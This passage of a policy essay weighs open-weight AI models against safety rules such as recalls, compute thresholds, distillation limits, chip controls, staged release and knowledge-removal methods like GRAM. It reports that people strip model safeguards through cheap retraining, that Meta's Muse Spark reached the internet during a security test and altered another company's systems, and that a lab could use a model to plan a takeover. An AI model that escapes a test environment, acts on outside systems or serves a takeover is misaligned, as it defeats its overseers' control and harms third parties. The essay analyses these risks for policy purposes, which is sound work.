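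Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the same body was promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Doing the same for AI would have a drawback, since many of the people best able to judge a model's hacking skills work for the NSA. A civilian tester would have to borrow them or pay enough to hire its own experts.

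## Where one remedy weakens the other

Many safety rules depend on someone still controlling the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. In turn, several rules that safety advocates want would reduce the supply or quality of open models. The two remedies conflict over recalls, thresholds, distillation, chips and the pace of frontier development.

### Recalling and monitoring a model

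In June 2026 the US government took Fable 5 off the market in one evening. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it, according to an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. No official could have withdrawn GLM-5.2 by sending a letter.

Monitoring also depends on the developer. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that a company serving a closed model can see what users ask, flag suspicious patterns and add filters. The developer of an open model can do none of this for people who run it on their own machines. California's requirement that developers report serious incidents within 15 days still applies to open models, but it produces fewer reports because the developer will learn of an incident only if a victim, a journalist or the police trace it back to the model.

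Users can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into the weights. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained to remove their safeguards. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which Casper says improves resistance about tenfold. But current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining at best, and an ordinary retraining job can run to thousands.

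The evidence that published weights cannot be recalled is strong, since even the companies that signed the July industry letter defending open weights concede the point. There is also some evidence of harm, though it is weaker. Casper reports that people who make sexual images of children prefer open models because they run offline, without moderation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A closed model might have refused to help, though the attacker might have jailbroken it.

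Export law gave developers a reason to publish their weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an American rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations but exempted weights that were already public. A lab would have needed a licence to send secret weights to certain countries, but not to post them for the whole world. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

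### Slipping under the threshold

Compute thresholds measure how much compute a developer used, but distillation and fine-tuning let people build a strong model without much compute. A company that trains on a better model's answers benefits somewhat from the compute that went into that model, but that compute doesn't count towards the company's own total. This may partly explain why Kimi K2.5 stayed below even the European threshold.

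Fine-tuning takes far less computation. The House committees say that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model for a few thousand dollars. At $4 per accelerator-hour, $4,000 buys 1,000 hours, or about 3.6 × 10²¹ calculations, roughly 1/28,000 of California's threshold. Someone who does this turns a model that refuses to help with hacking into one that helps, and no frontier law applies to them.

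A threshold low enough to cover this job would cover anyone who rents an eight-accelerator server for five days, including most university research groups. It would also remove the exemption meant to stop safety rules from protecting the largest firms. A compute threshold can therefore bind only the original developer, and only before publication.

A rule could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, whatever it cost to train. Amodei's call in July for testing "all sufficiently capable models" suggests this approach. But somebody has to at least briefly test a model to know whether it is capable enough, so small developers would have to deal with the regulator after all. The present thresholds hurt the public, who may believe that the law covers every dangerous model, and to a lesser extent the big labs, which pay for compliance when later developers of similar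 models do not.

### Distillation

Openness and safety advocates disagree most directly over distillation. The letter's signatories call it a widely used technique that belongs to a long tradition of building on earlier work. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation because it lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

The signatories and Amodei agree more than their quarrel suggests. The signatories accept that unlawful copying raises legitimate concerns and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against it. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, quotes that idea with approval and says he has the same measure in mind. But the signatories fear that a law against copying will end up banning a normal method, while Amodei fears a state-backed effort to overtake the United States. The critic Mike Masnick was unconvinced by Amodei's assurances.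 The headline of Masnick (2026), *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, goes on to say that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

Enforcing a crackdown is hard because each customer may look ordinary. Stout reports that Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few months. Only the company that owns the API can see the payments, the disguised connections and the patterns across accounts, so Stout thinks API owners should do the policing themselves. He adds that restricting open models instead would shield these companies from the consequences of their own weak security.

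Anthropic has started to do this. In October it stopped users from editing the history of a conversation with Claude, a trick that can draw out the model's reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). These defences need no new law, though they presumably inconvenience some honest developers too.

How much this matters depends on how much of open models' performance comes from copying. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wrote that K3's performance cannot "be explained away by distillation", and reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation is becoming less important. Ball's view deserves some weight because his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion.

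*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports that leading Chinese AI founders say their shortage of compute leaves them about two years behind. For a rough calculation, suppose the actual gap is five months. If distillation explains the entire 19-month difference, stopping it would widen the gap to two years. If it explains a quarter, the gap would grow to about ten months. With task length doubling every 5.5 months, a ten-month gap would mean closed models could handle tasks about 3.5 times as long as the best open models could, up from 1.9 times.

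A crackdown on open models would hurt a law office that runs a downloaded model and help the leading labs, which could charge more for longer. It would also give defenders more time to prepare for whatever open models will be able to do. Someone who worries mostly about the market should therefore oppose a crackdown, and someone who worries mostly about biological weapons should favour one, even if they agree on every fact.

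Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates of open models fear treating distillation as theft would also restrict models that were not distilled from others. A small developer would struggle to prove that its model was not, because chatbots now write so much of the text on the internet that almost any training set contains some of their answers.

### Chips and the supply of open models

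Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese labs, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. American chip controls target the Chinese state, but these labs need the same chips. Amodei sees a benefit in hampering "the training of models that are out of reach of US law". The controls also hamper the training of harmless and useful models, which he calls a public good.

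The US government is tightening the controls. When Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, he also said it had used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, targets such arrangements. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

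It is too early to measure the effect on open models, and even its direction is uncertain. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as partly a response to the shortage of compute. A lab without enough servers to meet worldwide demand can publish its weights and let others host them. Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of launching K3. Zixuan Li, a director at Z.ai, said in a late 2025 interview that Uren quotes that the company had to be open for the time being if it wanted anyone to adopt its models.

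If this is right, relaxing the controls could reduce the supply of open models, because a lab with plenty of chips can sell access itself. Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, already keeps some of its best models closed. Under tighter controls, Chinese labs would probably keep publishing but fall further behind. Just Security argues that controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI once people all over the world are adapting published models.

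Third countries may lose the most, although they have the least say. In June, two days after the Fable order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Brazil is now one of the five countries whose companies and public bodies need an American licence for advanced chips. American cloud companies operating in Brazil can largely avoid that requirement, so the rule encourages Brazilians to rent computing power from the firms that an independent model would let them do without.

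They depend on Beijing as well. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with the cheap telecoms equipment that Huawei sold around the world, where the profit and influence came from what buyers needed afterwards. China could also stop releasing the models. In July Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source", but in the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang expect it to review frontier models before release and keep the most sensitive ones at home.

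*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the consequences for countries that want AI of their own. A government that has already downloaded Qwen would keep it whatever happens, but it would lose the next version. Because models go out of date within a year or so, the next version is most of what it was counting on.

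### The ban that officials considered

A ban on Chinese open models would have been the sharpest conflict between the two remedies. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign companies to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

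After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios reported on 20 July that parts of the administration were reviving an earlier effort to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, by China's Zhang (2026). Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. The source does not name the labs, and Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban.

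The legal difficulty is that most of the government's tools apply to companies and transactions, while an open model is a file that anyone can copy. Stout goes through the options:

- **Entity List.** It restricts what Americans send to a listed company. It doesn't stop an American from downloading what that company has published.
- **Export rules.** They generally leave out software that is freely available to the public.
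- **Emergency economic powers.** The law behind many sanctions exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.
- **Purchasing bans and orders against a company's services.** These have the best chance in court. The US used such an order against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) is already on the US Entity List, but it has still released what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considers the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to the House committees. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, holds that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether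 weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless.

Forbidding businesses to use Chinese models would also do little to stop the attackers it was aimed at. Amodei argues convincingly that somebody planning a cyberattack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. The ban would mainly raise costs for law-abiding companies and protect American labs from competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research".

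In the end the administration acted much more narrowly, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products made by DeepSeek or built on it by other companies, and to remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but the government did not publish it until 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. As of mid-October, Zhou found, the administration had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

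Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry also objected to recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets.

The issue remains open. On 20 November the House committees compared Chinese models with Huawei's equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They warned that a model is harder to remove than a radio mast because people can rename it and build it into other products. That is a fair reason to act early, but also to doubt that a ban would work. The committees' recommendations begin with building a competitive American alternative and finding out which Chinese models American organisations are running.

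### Slowing the frontier

Any lead the closed labs have over open models also gives defenders time to prepare for the capabilities open models may gain. If the leading labs slow down and open developers do not, power spreads faster, but defenders have less time.

In this example, a leader that is four months ahead agrees to work at half speed from today, while an open developer continues at full speed. The last column shows what happens if the open developer depends on copying the leader.

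| New ability that would have taken the leader | Leader has it | Independent open developer has it | Warning | Warning if the open developer copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time (it has it today) | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1 month at full speed | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2 months at full speed | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 4 months at full speed | Month 8 | Month 8 | none | 4 months |

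An open developer that can progress without copying shortens the warning with every new ability, and after month 8 its model is the frontier. A developer that can only copy stays four months behind throughout. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants both a slower frontier and a crackdown on distillation. If the crackdown worked, the surviving open labs would be those that don't need to copy, and a slowdown would let them catch up. Chip controls would hold them back somewhat, which is presumably one reason he wants those too.

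There is some evidence of how much a few months of warning is worth. An American frontier lab reported in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, the House committees say. Anthropic had held that model back from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The committees conclude that nobody can assume any longer that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. But five months fits comfortably within the four to seven that AISI had already measured. The lag was real, and it was about as short as people had warned. (The lab that made the comparison competes with Z.ai.)

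Companies with early access to Mythos had those months to fix flaws before the open model arrived. Hospitals, small firms and volunteers who maintain free software mostly lacked that access, so a shorter warning would hurt them less than it might seem and hurt the companies that had it more. A shorter warning would hurt everyone more in biology, where even a year is too little time to prepare.

The table sets the collisions side by side.

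| Rule | How it collides with open weights | Evidence | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and monitoring | Nobody can withdraw or watch a model on private machines | Strong; openness advocates concede it | Victims of misuse |
| Compute thresholds | Copying and retraining take a tiny fraction of the legal limit | Strong for retraining, disputed for distillation | The public; labs that must comply |
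| Limits on distillation | They widen the gap between open and closed models | Direction likely, size unknown | Open developers and their customers |
| Chip controls | They hold back the Chinese labs that supply the best open models | Mixed; scarcity also encourages publication | Third countries, users of cheap models |
| Slowing the frontier | Open models catch up and the warning shrinks | Arithmetic, plus one case in hacking | Defenders, above all in biology |

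### Where the two remedies do not collide

A halt to frontier training doesn't require a ban on open models. Stopping AI from becoming more capable means stopping large training runs, and the models people have already downloaded come from runs that are finished. The halt would apply equally to labs that plan to publish their next model and labs that plan to sell it, and everybody could go on using existing models. *How much benefit does a pause/pace cost us*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world in which frontier training stops, the weights of the best models become public, and people continue to retrain them and build products around them.

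Retraining would still improve the models somewhat. If a team were allowed perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year, it could retrain a model that took 10²⁶ calculations with another 10²⁴, about a sixth of what it took to train Kimi K2.5 from scratch. Whoever enforced the halt would therefore have to decide how much retraining to allow, and would face the same problem with thresholds on a smaller scale.

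The halt also has to cover every country with enough chips, or it turns into the slowdown in the table above. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open models defeat every approach to safety except stopping hardware production. Such a moratorium would leave published weights alone, but if nobody could buy new chips, the four companies that own most of the world's AI compute would keep their share of it indefinitely.

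In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a reason not to hurry to restrict open weights. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people want, he writes, so the big companies have no solution for hobbyists to ruin. If the companies did find one, open models would lag behind theirs, which would give the companies' models time to help everyone else prepare.

Rules on what labs do internally conflict with openness even less. California's confidential reports on internal use, outside evaluators who work inside a lab, and protection for whistleblowers all concern models that nobody outside the lab has, and none of them restricts published weights. A lab that published its best model the day it finished training would have almost no hidden lead to report, so more openness makes the reporting rule easier to satisfy. Openness advocates have their own reason to want these rules, because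 open weights are no remedy for a model that its owner never releases.

The same is true of rules on the state. A law that forbids the police to use fully autonomous weapons, or to analyse bulk data on citizens without a warrant, applies equally to a force that downloads Kimi K3 and one that buys Claude. Open weights make such a law more necessary in one respect, because a government that downloads a model doesn't have to sign a contract in which the developer could prohibit mass surveillance.

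## Proposals that combine the two

A country could regulate labs' internal work and governments' use of AI while still encouraging open models. Several people want to go further, with schemes that both spread advanced AI and guard against its dangers. Some supporters call this approach defensive accelerationism.

The proposals differ in which routes to concentrated power they close (the market, gatekeeping, a lab's internal lead, or force) and who makes the decisions. They also differ in what anyone can do if a published model proves dangerous, and whether a few companies still own most of the compute.

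| Scheme | Routes it narrows | Who decides | If a published model proves dangerous | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after testing | Market and gatekeeping, for models that pass | Government testers or the developer | Nobody can recall it | Stays concentrated |
| Release after a delay | Market and gatekeeping, with a lag | Whoever judges two models equal | Nobody can recall it, but defenders have had more time | Stays concentrated |
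| Removing dangerous knowledge | Market and gatekeeping | Whoever chooses what to remove | Users may have trained the knowledge back in | Stays concentrated |
| Antitrust relief in return for weights | Market and gatekeeping | Congress and outside evaluators | Nobody can recall it | Stays concentrated |
| Public research commons | Gatekeeping in research | Its funders and managers | Depends on what it publishes | Spreads a little |
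| Sharing the strongest models among institutions | Internal lead and force | The institutions that hold them | Nothing is public, so withdrawal is possible | Stays concentrated unless they get chips too |

### Release after testing

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers publish weights only when tests show that it is safe enough. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and the test methods. Most models would stay fully open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer would offer downloads only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its data. Other researchers could use it in a closed environment without handling the weights. The report accepts that some models might never be released.

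They complain that each developer now sets its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general benchmark. The authors admit that general benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, but one company's caution achieves little if another gives away a similar model. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei similarly writes that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might join in testing for biological weapons risks because it has the same interest in preventing such weapons.

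The most detailed version of this scheme is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. It sorts models into green (publish), yellow (release in stages or to vetted users) and red (suspend the release). It assesses a model by what a skilled, well-funded team could get it to do after retraining, because its behaviour at release is a poor guide to that. It also sets lower thresholds for restricting open models than closed ones, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw weights after publishing them.

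Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how close a model is to the frontier. A model stronger than the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at the frontier would get standard tests, and one well behind it would get a simplified check. This partly answers the objection that testing overburdens small developers. A university model that is a year out of date adds little danger if criminals can already use something better.

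But the frontier moves, and a model well behind it in 2028 may be able to do things that would alarm people today. An open model also has to be compared with what a criminal can actually get. A closed model that refuses to help with a cyberattack is a poor baseline for an open one whose refusals anybody can remove. Tse and colleagues partly deal with these problems by keeping fixed red lines and asking developers to review whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

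Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 in stages this summer. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This is presumably the model that an American lab rated level with Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. Unless that lab exaggerated, Z.ai made freely available a capability that Anthropic would not put on general sale. The case shows that the outcome of a staged release depends heavily on who runs the safety tests.

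SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, similarly plans to start with a monitored API and move to full publication if the evidence supports it.

Government testers would be more independent, but they would need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the requirement would have little effect unless the agency finished its evaluations on time. A government tester could probably handle the roughly five frontier labs the institute counts, but dozens of open developers around the world would be harder.

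American officials and commentators disagree on whether open models belong in the federal review. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends leaving them out. It argues that users retrain open models so quickly that a test of the original could be obsolete within days and still give people false confidence, and that mandatory testing would favour the largest companies. The speed of retraining is a good reason to test retrained versions before release, as Tse and colleagues recommend, though nobody can try every modification in advance.

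An August article in Tech Policy Press takes the opposite side, using Meta as its example. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. The writer saw no reason to test a model less strictly just because anyone could download it.

### Release after a delay

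A simpler rule than safety testing would delay the release of every strong open model. For example, a law could let developers publish weights once a closed model of equal capability has been on public sale for six months. If the closed model went on sale in month 0, developers could publish equally capable open models from month 6.

| Open developer compared with the closed lab | Finishes an equal model | May publish | Extra wait |
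|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months behind | Month 7 | Month 7 | None |
| 4 months behind | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| 1 month behind | Month 1 | Month 6 | 5 months |
| 2 months ahead | 2 months before month 0 | Month 6 | 8 months |

If the natural gap is four months, the rule lengthens it to six. With task length doubling every 5.5 months, closed models could then handle tasks about 2.1 times as long as the best open models could, instead of 1.7 times. If task length doubled every three months, the ratio would be 4 instead of 2.5.

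The two-month wait does not add up from one model to the next, because the open developer can train a successor in the meantime. It can also sell access to the finished model through an API. During the wait, though, it would be a closed lab, and it might decide to stay closed to keep the income.

The six-month rule would have almost no effect on hacking tools, where people want it most, because Epoch AI's latest estimate of the gap in hacking ability is already six to seven months. It would delay models that are good at building websites. Officials would also have to decide what "equal" means. Kimi K3 came first at building websites but was far behind at professional knowledge work, so it could count as equal to very different closed models depending on the test.

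Closed labs would also control when the six months begin. Mythos Preview did not go on general sale, so it would never have started the six months, and an open model of the same strength would have had to wait for another closed model to reach the public. Government testing would also add to the delay. If officials hold a closed model for two months before it goes on sale, the open equivalent comes out eight months after the lab's own staff began using the closed one. A law could avoid this by starting the six months when a lab first uses a model internally, but regulators would then need reliable reports from inside the lab.

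Gold's proposed law would set the delay to zero, so the weights would be due on the day a company offers a model to the public.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues against deliberately keeping open models behind the frontier. He noticed that companies were already doing this. OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta, which had once championed open models at the frontier, was citing safety as a reason to withhold its best models. If that becomes the norm, he writes, workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", which he calls digital feudalism.

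Brooks thinks governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only on solid evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce in a less burdensome way, such as by controlling the ingredients for weapons. He also objects to exemptions for small models, because an open developer whose model grows past the threshold suddenly faces legal duties written with closed models in mind.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer true for hacking. His point about dependence still holds, though more for some users than others. A law office that summarises letters would hardly notice whether its model was four or six months old, but a start-up might lose its customers to a competitor with the newest closed model. Brooks would also accept independent evaluations before release, with the results shared with government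 institutes and a written explanation of the decision to publish. He is therefore fairly close to Amodei on testing, and they mainly disagree about what should happen to a model that does badly.

Safety advocates have a simpler objection, which is that every delay expires. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but in Amodei's view a defence against an engineered virus takes years, so a short delay would leave the danger almost as large as before. If the law required a three-year wait to allow for this, and progress continued at the same rate, closed models could by then handle tasks about 90 times as long as the newest open ones could. Few people would want the open models for demanding work, and most of the benefit of openness would be lost.

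### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The problem would be much easier to solve if developers could publish a model that was good at everything except biological weapons. They can leave dangerous text out of the training data, but a lab that also wanted a full version for vaccine researchers would have to train a second model, at enormous cost.

Researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, tried to get several versions from one training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method GRAM. It works like this:

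1. They add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on ordinary text, the general weights learn in the usual way.
3. When it trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. The virology module always learns from the result, while in the main experiment the general weights learned from it only half the time.
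4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of what the model learned from those papers goes with it.

One training run with four modules gives 16 possible versions, since each module can be present or absent. A developer could give vetted laboratories a version with the virology module and publish one without it.

The first test of GRAM used two million simple children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. A model's score on a topic was how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that topic equally well. On one removed topic, stories about a deadline, GRAM scored 61 percent, compared with 65 percent for a model that had never seen such stories. On the topics that were kept, GRAM scored 95 percent. The score on the removed topic did not fall to zero because a model trained on other stories can still predict much of any story.

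They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as leaving that subject's data out of training, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. When the researchers took the labels off half the data, GRAM removed subjects better than filtering did, which is encouraging because nobody has complete labels for the whole internet.

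Amodei cited this work in July as a promising way to make open models safer. The results are still a long way from being applied to a published frontier model.

- **Size.** The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so.
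- **What the tests measured.** The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and did not check whether anyone could use them for a real task. The gap between models with and without a module grew with size, but in absolute terms the larger models still knew more about the deleted subjects than the smaller ones did.
- **Retraining.** The simulated attacker retrained the model on about half a million tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover part of the knowledge.
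- **Supplying the knowledge again.** Someone could paste virology papers into the conversation. In an online discussion of the method, Roland and colleagues replied that the developer of a closed model could still watch for this. Nobody can watch an open model on a private machine.
- **Tangled subjects.** Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. Hacking is probably the hardest case, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it also understands how to break it. Hugging Face needed exactly that understanding when it investigated the July attack.

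Other researchers have measured how long such protection lasts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that filtering worked in protein models, but that about $80 of computing could undo it even in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by both filtering out a subject and suppressing it throughout training. Their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much retraining to recover medical knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone. That is progress, but if the same factor applied to the protein models, undoing the protection would still cost only about $1,600.

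Someone also has to decide which knowledge is dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety techniques, points out that filtering lets a developer suppress any subject it chooses. A government could order labs to remove all knowledge of a massacre from their models, and users might never find out. GRAM would make this easier, since one training run could produce both a censored version for the public and a full one for officials. Howard's objection applies here too, because insiders would keep the full model while everyone else got the reduced one.

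### Antitrust relief in return for weights

None of these schemes gives a closed lab a reason to publish anything. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose one in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October paper from the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank that generally favours free markets.

Antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. AI labs that agreed to slow down together could violate it, and labs worry that even sharing information about attacks might too. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to protect legitimate cooperation on security risks.

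Gupta and his co-authors would give this protection only to labs that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. They argue that developers build on Chinese models largely because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them. The leading labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. With a regular supply, many hosts could compete to sell access to American models at close to the cost of the computing.

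The scheme's advantage is that it forces nobody to publish, but its details could easily go wrong. A lab could satisfy a loose law by releasing a small or outdated model. The evaluation also gives labs a reason to fail, because a lab that failed would keep its weights private and might keep its antitrust protection too. To remove that incentive, Congress would have to take the protection away from labs whose models kept failing. But this would punish labs for having dangerous models by forbidding them to cooperate on safety, which is the opposite of what safety advocates want.

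Opponents of concentrated markets dislike the other half of the bargain, an exemption that would let the three largest sellers agree on how fast to improve their products. The Trump administration has called the labs' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The exemption could easily help the sellers agree on other things, and the open models would have to be good enough to make up for that risk.

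Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a much more modest law, which would require large labs to publish small models distilled from their biggest ones and trained in a similar way. Outsiders could look for faults in the small models and develop safety methods that also work on the large ones. This would help researchers a great deal and add little danger, since the models would be weak, but it would not give businesses an alternative to buying from the labs.

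### A public research commons

Konwinski's proposed commons would go further than rules about companies' models by creating a new developer. Universities, companies, governments and donors would pay for a shared research institution with its own top researchers and frontier-scale compute. He sees it as the alternative both to a few secretive labs and to "openness at all costs".

The academics Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez make a similar proposal for a different reason. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), they argue that open weights cannot currently solve the problem. Open models well behind the frontier are fairly safe but leave the labs in control, and governments will not tolerate open models at the frontier while nobody can make their safeguards last. Asawa and Gonzalez worry most that almost everyone who understands frontier AI works for a company that sells it, so officials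 who want advice on regulating the labs have to ask the labs themselves.

Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions that can study the strongest models, train researchers and advise governments, without always publishing weights. Labs already let some outsiders test their models, but the labs choose who gets in, what they may examine and when their access ends. Asawa and Gonzalez would take those choices away from the labs. They compare the arrangement with patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for explaining the invention to the public.

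The commons is the only one of these proposals that gives compute to people who don't already have it, so its budget matters. With $1 billion a year, it could rent enough compute for about nine training runs at California's threshold, but would have nothing left for experiments or salaries. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. Konwinski concedes that a commons will never match the largest labs, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to methods the labs have overlooked.

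A commons might not need to match the leaders, since followers can skip the leaders' failed experiments. It could then supply open models that no company could cut off by changing its strategy. The Swiss consortium has already done this on a small scale.

Money is also the easiest way to control it. A parliament that votes on the budget every year can threaten the researchers, and so can a lab that donates the chips. Asawa and Gonzalez recall that OpenAI and others began with similar ideals and changed when they needed more money than a non-profit could raise, so they ask for support "in perpetuity". An endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would need $20 billion to provide $1 billion annually. (All three writers belong to the research community that would receive the money.)

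Safety advocates also have reason to be cautious. If the commons trains frontier models, it becomes another competitor in the race that Bostrom worried about. If it publishes them, it faces the same problems as any other open developer. If it keeps them private, its managers become gatekeepers, though they would at least have no product to protect.

### Sharing the strongest models among institutions

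Testing, delay and a commons would do little about a lab that secretly uses its best model to gain power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, proposes sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties, which does not require anyone to publish weights.

Under such an arrangement, if a lab had a model far better than anything on sale, a government testing body, the legislature's auditors, the courts and a few universities would get to use it as soon as the lab's own staff did. If the lab's leaders used the model to plan a takeover, these institutions could use it to spot the plan and prepare against it. They could also use it to search the lab's other systems for hidden loyalties, which a weaker model might miss. Their access would hinder a president who wanted to use the model against political opponents in the same way.

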